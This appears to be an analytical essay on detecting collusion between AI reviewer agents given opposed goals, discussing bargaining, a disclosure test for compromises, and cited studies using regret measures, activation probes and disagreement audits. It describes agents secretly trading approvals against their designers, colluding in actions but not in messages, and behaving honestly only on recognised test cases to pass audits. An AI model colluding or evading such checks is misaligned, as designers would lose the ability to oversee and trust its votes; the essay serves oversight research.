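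But the gains to those who make a deal don't show how it affects anyone else. Caution gains only 1 point if Growth moves the production line, compared with 6 from the swap, so it prefers the deal that harms the designers. It might also attach a harmful condition to the useful compromise, by agreeing to the move only if Growth approves project B as well. That package would give Growth 4 points and Caution 11. It scores higher than the move alone under Nash's bargaining rule, which multiplies the two gains, because 4 × 11 is 44 and 8 × 1 is only 8. The designers would then lose 1 point instead of gaining 2.

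Forethought distinguishes what each side gains by trading from how good the world is afterwards, and treats the second as what ultimately matters. It also warns that someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to win concessions from someone who does. If only a few people hold power, the bargain may leave out everyone else's views, and under majority rule the majority may ban things that only a minority values. Tomasik concedes that "might makes right" in effect, because bargains reflect power.

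If the agents had interests that mattered morally, forbidding them to settle might wrong them, because the designers would be prolonging a quarrel that both agents want to end. A lack of complaints wouldn't show that the agents were fine, since people could design digital minds never to complain, as Forethought points out. Some human jobs carry similar limits. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer may not trade one defendant's conviction for another's acquittal, even if both lawyers would gain. This hardly seems to wrong them, but unlike the agents, they chose their profession and can leave it. Designers who take the possibility of wronging the agents seriously could compensate them with something else they value, or give them opposed tasks without making them want opposed outcomes.

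### A test for compromises

A workable rule would allow opposed agents to compromise if they disclose the deal, somebody can revoke it, and the people it affects have a say. An agent can apply this rule without guessing its designers' preferences.

Disclosure has to reach someone who can act on it before the deal takes effect. The wiki messages were public, but that offers no protection until someone reads them. If two reviewers swap approvals, each should also record how it would have voted on each project alone. The designers would then see that Caution still objects to A and Growth still objects to B, which the two approvals would otherwise hide.

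A deal is easy to revoke while it exists only as votes but hard to revoke once the company has built the production line, so the designers could delay approvals that depend on a bargain. They could undo a merger more easily if they kept copies of the original agents and their instructions and the merged agent could not refuse to be replaced.

People other than the designers may also deserve a say. The workers on a new production line would bear most of the risk of accidents, and the designers might be willing to accept that risk on their behalf. Giving every affected person a veto would block almost everything, but under a simple majority vote, everyone else could outvote the few people who work on the line. At a minimum, someone who represents the workers should be able to delay the project and present the workers' objections to whoever decides.

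The moved production line could easily pass this test. The swap would pass only if the designers and workers saw and accepted it, perhaps because they decided they had undervalued inspections. But agents won't disclose a deal they want to hide, and a tacit deal may leave them nothing to disclose. The designers therefore need ways to detect unreported deals.

### Comparing results with the assigned goal

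Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure collusion by how much it damages the goal that the designers assigned. In their tests, teams of AI agents allocate hospital resources, divide up software jobs or schedule meetings. Each agent controls some of the decisions, and a formula F gives the team's score for every combination of decisions. A group within the team is collusive to degree Δ if its decisions lead to

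F(best result) − F(actual result) ≥ Δ.

The left-hand side is the team's regret. When nobody can be sure what the best result is, the researchers compare the actual result with what the team achieves in normal operation.

For projects A and B, the best result for the designers is 0 and the swap gives them −6, so the regret is 6. But regret alone doesn't prove collusion. If Caution mistakenly vetoed the moved production line, the designers would miss out on 2 points, so the regret would be 2 even though both reviewers were honest.

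Agents may also be only partly disloyal. Nakamura and colleagues describe such an agent as maximising

(1 − λ) · F_n + λ · F_c,

where F_n is the assigned goal, F_c is the group's hidden goal and λ is the weight on the hidden goal. Suppose F_n is the designers' score and F_c is the sum of the two reviewers' scores. Passing A and B is then worth −6(1 − λ) + 12λ, which is positive if λ is above one third. With these numbers, reviewers that gave the designers' goal more than two thirds of the weight would refuse the swap.

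A group can also help itself without lowering the team's score. The researchers therefore calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own decision. The group's coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside it minus the average regret of those inside it.

In the main experiment, two agents on each team got a private channel. Some pairs had only their ordinary instructions, while others had instructions to maximise their joint reward. GPT-5.4 rated the conversations from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion. The table compares how 19 models behaved with and without a private channel.

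| Instructions | Pair's advantage rose | Collusion rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11 models | 2 models |
| Maximise joint reward | 15 models | 15 models |

Nakamura and colleagues interpret the first row as evidence of hidden collusion, which appears in what agents do but not in what they write. The counts alone don't support this well because they include any rise above zero. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were as likely to rise as to fall, 11 or more of the 19 models would still show a rise about a third of the time, while 15 or more would do so only 1% of the time. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication. In one private message from a pair with ordinary instructions, an agent claims a task and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work, which is normal teamwork.

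Some agents showed the opposite mismatch, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". They planned to collude in their messages but often acted honestly. A monitor that reads only messages would therefore raise false alarms about some pairs and miss collusion in others.

The hospital tests show that watching the overall result isn't enough to detect a forbidden deal. Some groups had instructions to benefit themselves while leaving the hospital's total score unchanged. When such a group included the agent that controls shared supplies, the group's own regret was 0.02 to 0.08, while overall regret stayed at 0.04 to 0.09, about the same as in honest teams. Groups of ordinary departments had much less success, with regret of 0.2 to 0.32. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that agents with this much control need closer monitoring. By that reasoning, a reviewer with a veto needs closer monitoring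 too.

Engineered disagreement makes these measures hard to use. Growth and Caution are the whole team, so there are no agents outside the group to compare them with. Each test is also a single decision without memory, so the agents can't take turns. Above all, calculating regret requires a formula for what the designers want, and designers who rely on opposed reviewers usually don't have one. They could still calculate regret for old projects with known results, or for invented cases where they have settled the right decision in advance.

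### Reading the agents' internal activity

Rose and colleagues instead looked for collusion in the models' activations, the numbers a language model computes as it processes text. They ran committees of four agents through each of 50 scenarios twice, once with honest members and once with some members instructed to secretly steer the vote. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that turns an agent's activations into a suspicion score.

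They combined the members' scores in several ways, one of which subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, which suggests that two members are behaving differently from the rest. This comparison also needs honest agents in the group, so it wouldn't work on a pair that is colluding.

The researchers measured the probes' performance by the chance that a random collusive run scores higher than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The probes reached 1.00 on all four open-weight models tested, in scenarios like those in training. They also worked on a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and signalled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk. The best method for each model scored 0.99 to 1.00 on that game. Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 such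 games by reading the transcripts, even with examples from the probes' training data.

Detection was weaker on six new kinds of task, such as sabotaging code reviews and slanting news stories. With the alarm set to go off in 1% of honest runs, the best method on one Llama model caught 38% of collusive runs. At those rates, a detector used on 10,000 reviews, 100 of which involved a deal, would raise 38 correct alarms and 99 false ones.

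Evidence from repeated reviews could help. Rose and colleagues describe a method, which they have not yet tested at scale, that starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each review by

P(this result if there is a deal) / P(this result if there is no deal).

With the detector above, an alarm multiplies the total by 38, and a review without one multiplies it by 0.62/0.99, or about 0.63. If the designers act only when the total reaches 100, they have at most a 1% chance of ever accusing an honest pair, however long they watch. A continuing deal would reach 100 within seven reviews about four times in five. Both probabilities assume that the probe's errors are independent from one review to the next. They won't be independent if something about Caution's normal way of working tends to set off the probe, because it will do so every week.

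The probes did much worse on agents without instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues applied them to 480 rounds of the game in which agents can accept each other's work without being able to check it, and at least one agent did so in 229 rounds. Three of the five methods were no better than guessing, and the best scored 0.73. Another model judged that the agents' writing contained reasoning about collusion in only 2 of those 229 rounds. The researchers can't tell whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement. If each agent had learned separately to accept work it couldn't check, there was no collusion for the probes to detect.

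This suggests that the probes partly detect what happens inside a model that has secret instructions. Growth and Caution might gradually start trading without hiding anything, and their activations might then look ordinary. To use the probes, designers also need a model's activations, which companies that sell access to their models usually don't provide.

### Auditing the disagreement itself

Whatever the cause, a deal between opposed reviewers should make them disagree less, and designers can count disagreements without reading messages or activations. Suppose Growth and Caution split on 30% of projects before they began working together. A year later, the designers give them 200 test cases. If nothing has changed, the expected number of splits is 200 × 0.3 = 60, with a standard deviation of

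√(200 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 6.5.

If the reviewers split on only 40 cases, that is about three standard deviations below the expected number. Chance alone would produce a count this low about once in a thousand audits.

This assumes the 30% is accurate. If it comes from only 200 earlier cases, it has its own margin of error, and the difference between 60 and 40 shrinks to 2.3 standard deviations. Using the same cases both times gives better evidence, because the designers can see which votes changed. The audit is also poor at detecting a narrow deal. If the reviewers traded away only a tenth of their disagreements, splits would fall from 30% to 27%, and the designers would need about 2,100 cases for that drop to reach three standard deviations.

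A low count shows that the reviewers have stopped disagreeing about something, but not why. They may have traded approvals, or one may have given way, as models often do in discussion. The developer may have updated the underlying model and made both reviewers more lenient. Caution may even have learned that some of its old objections were mistaken, in which case less disagreement is an improvement.

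The individual votes give some clues. If the agents are trading, approvals should rise for both production lines and inspection programmes. If the Caution agent has just given way, it will approve more production lines and get nothing in return. If fresh copies of the agents that have never met also agree more than they used to, the model itself has probably changed.

In Cahyono's experiments, agents could bid points for their partner's complete log before judging its work. Colluding agents bid 7.2 points on average and fresh agents bid 10.8, but the drop came from earlier rounds of rewarded play. Agents whose histories Cahyono had saved just before they began colluding bid only 6.8. Comparing colluding agents only with fresh ones would therefore wrongly suggest that collusion had reduced their interest in checking. An audit should compare the reviewers with earlier versions of themselves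 as well as with fresh agents.

The test conditions also have to match the real work. When Cahyono closed the channel between colluding agents, they accepted only 4 of 60 pieces of work. Designers who separated Growth and Caution for the audit might likewise see healthy disagreement that disappears when the two are reconnected.

Reviewers that can tell a test case from a real project may pass the test. Suppose they split on only 10% of real projects but return to the normal 30% whenever they recognise a test. If they recognise half of the 200 test cases, the designers should expect 40 splits, few enough to reveal the problem but not its full size. If they recognise nine tenths, the expected number is 56, less than one standard deviation below the normal 60.

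Designers can avoid this by counting split votes on real projects, but then the mix of projects may change. If Growth learns which production lines Caution will veto and stops proposing them, the reviewers will disagree less often because the check is working. The designers could therefore show each real project to fresh copies of both reviewers that have no contact with each other, and compare the copies' votes with the official ones. A growing gap would suggest that something in the reviewers' shared history had changed their votes. The comparison would miss any cooperation that the copies also choose without contact.

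Designers should also avoid rewarding the reviewers for reaching the expected number of splits, because they could easily meet a quota by disagreeing about projects neither cares about. Designers should instead treat a low count as a reason to read the files on projects where a veto disappeared.
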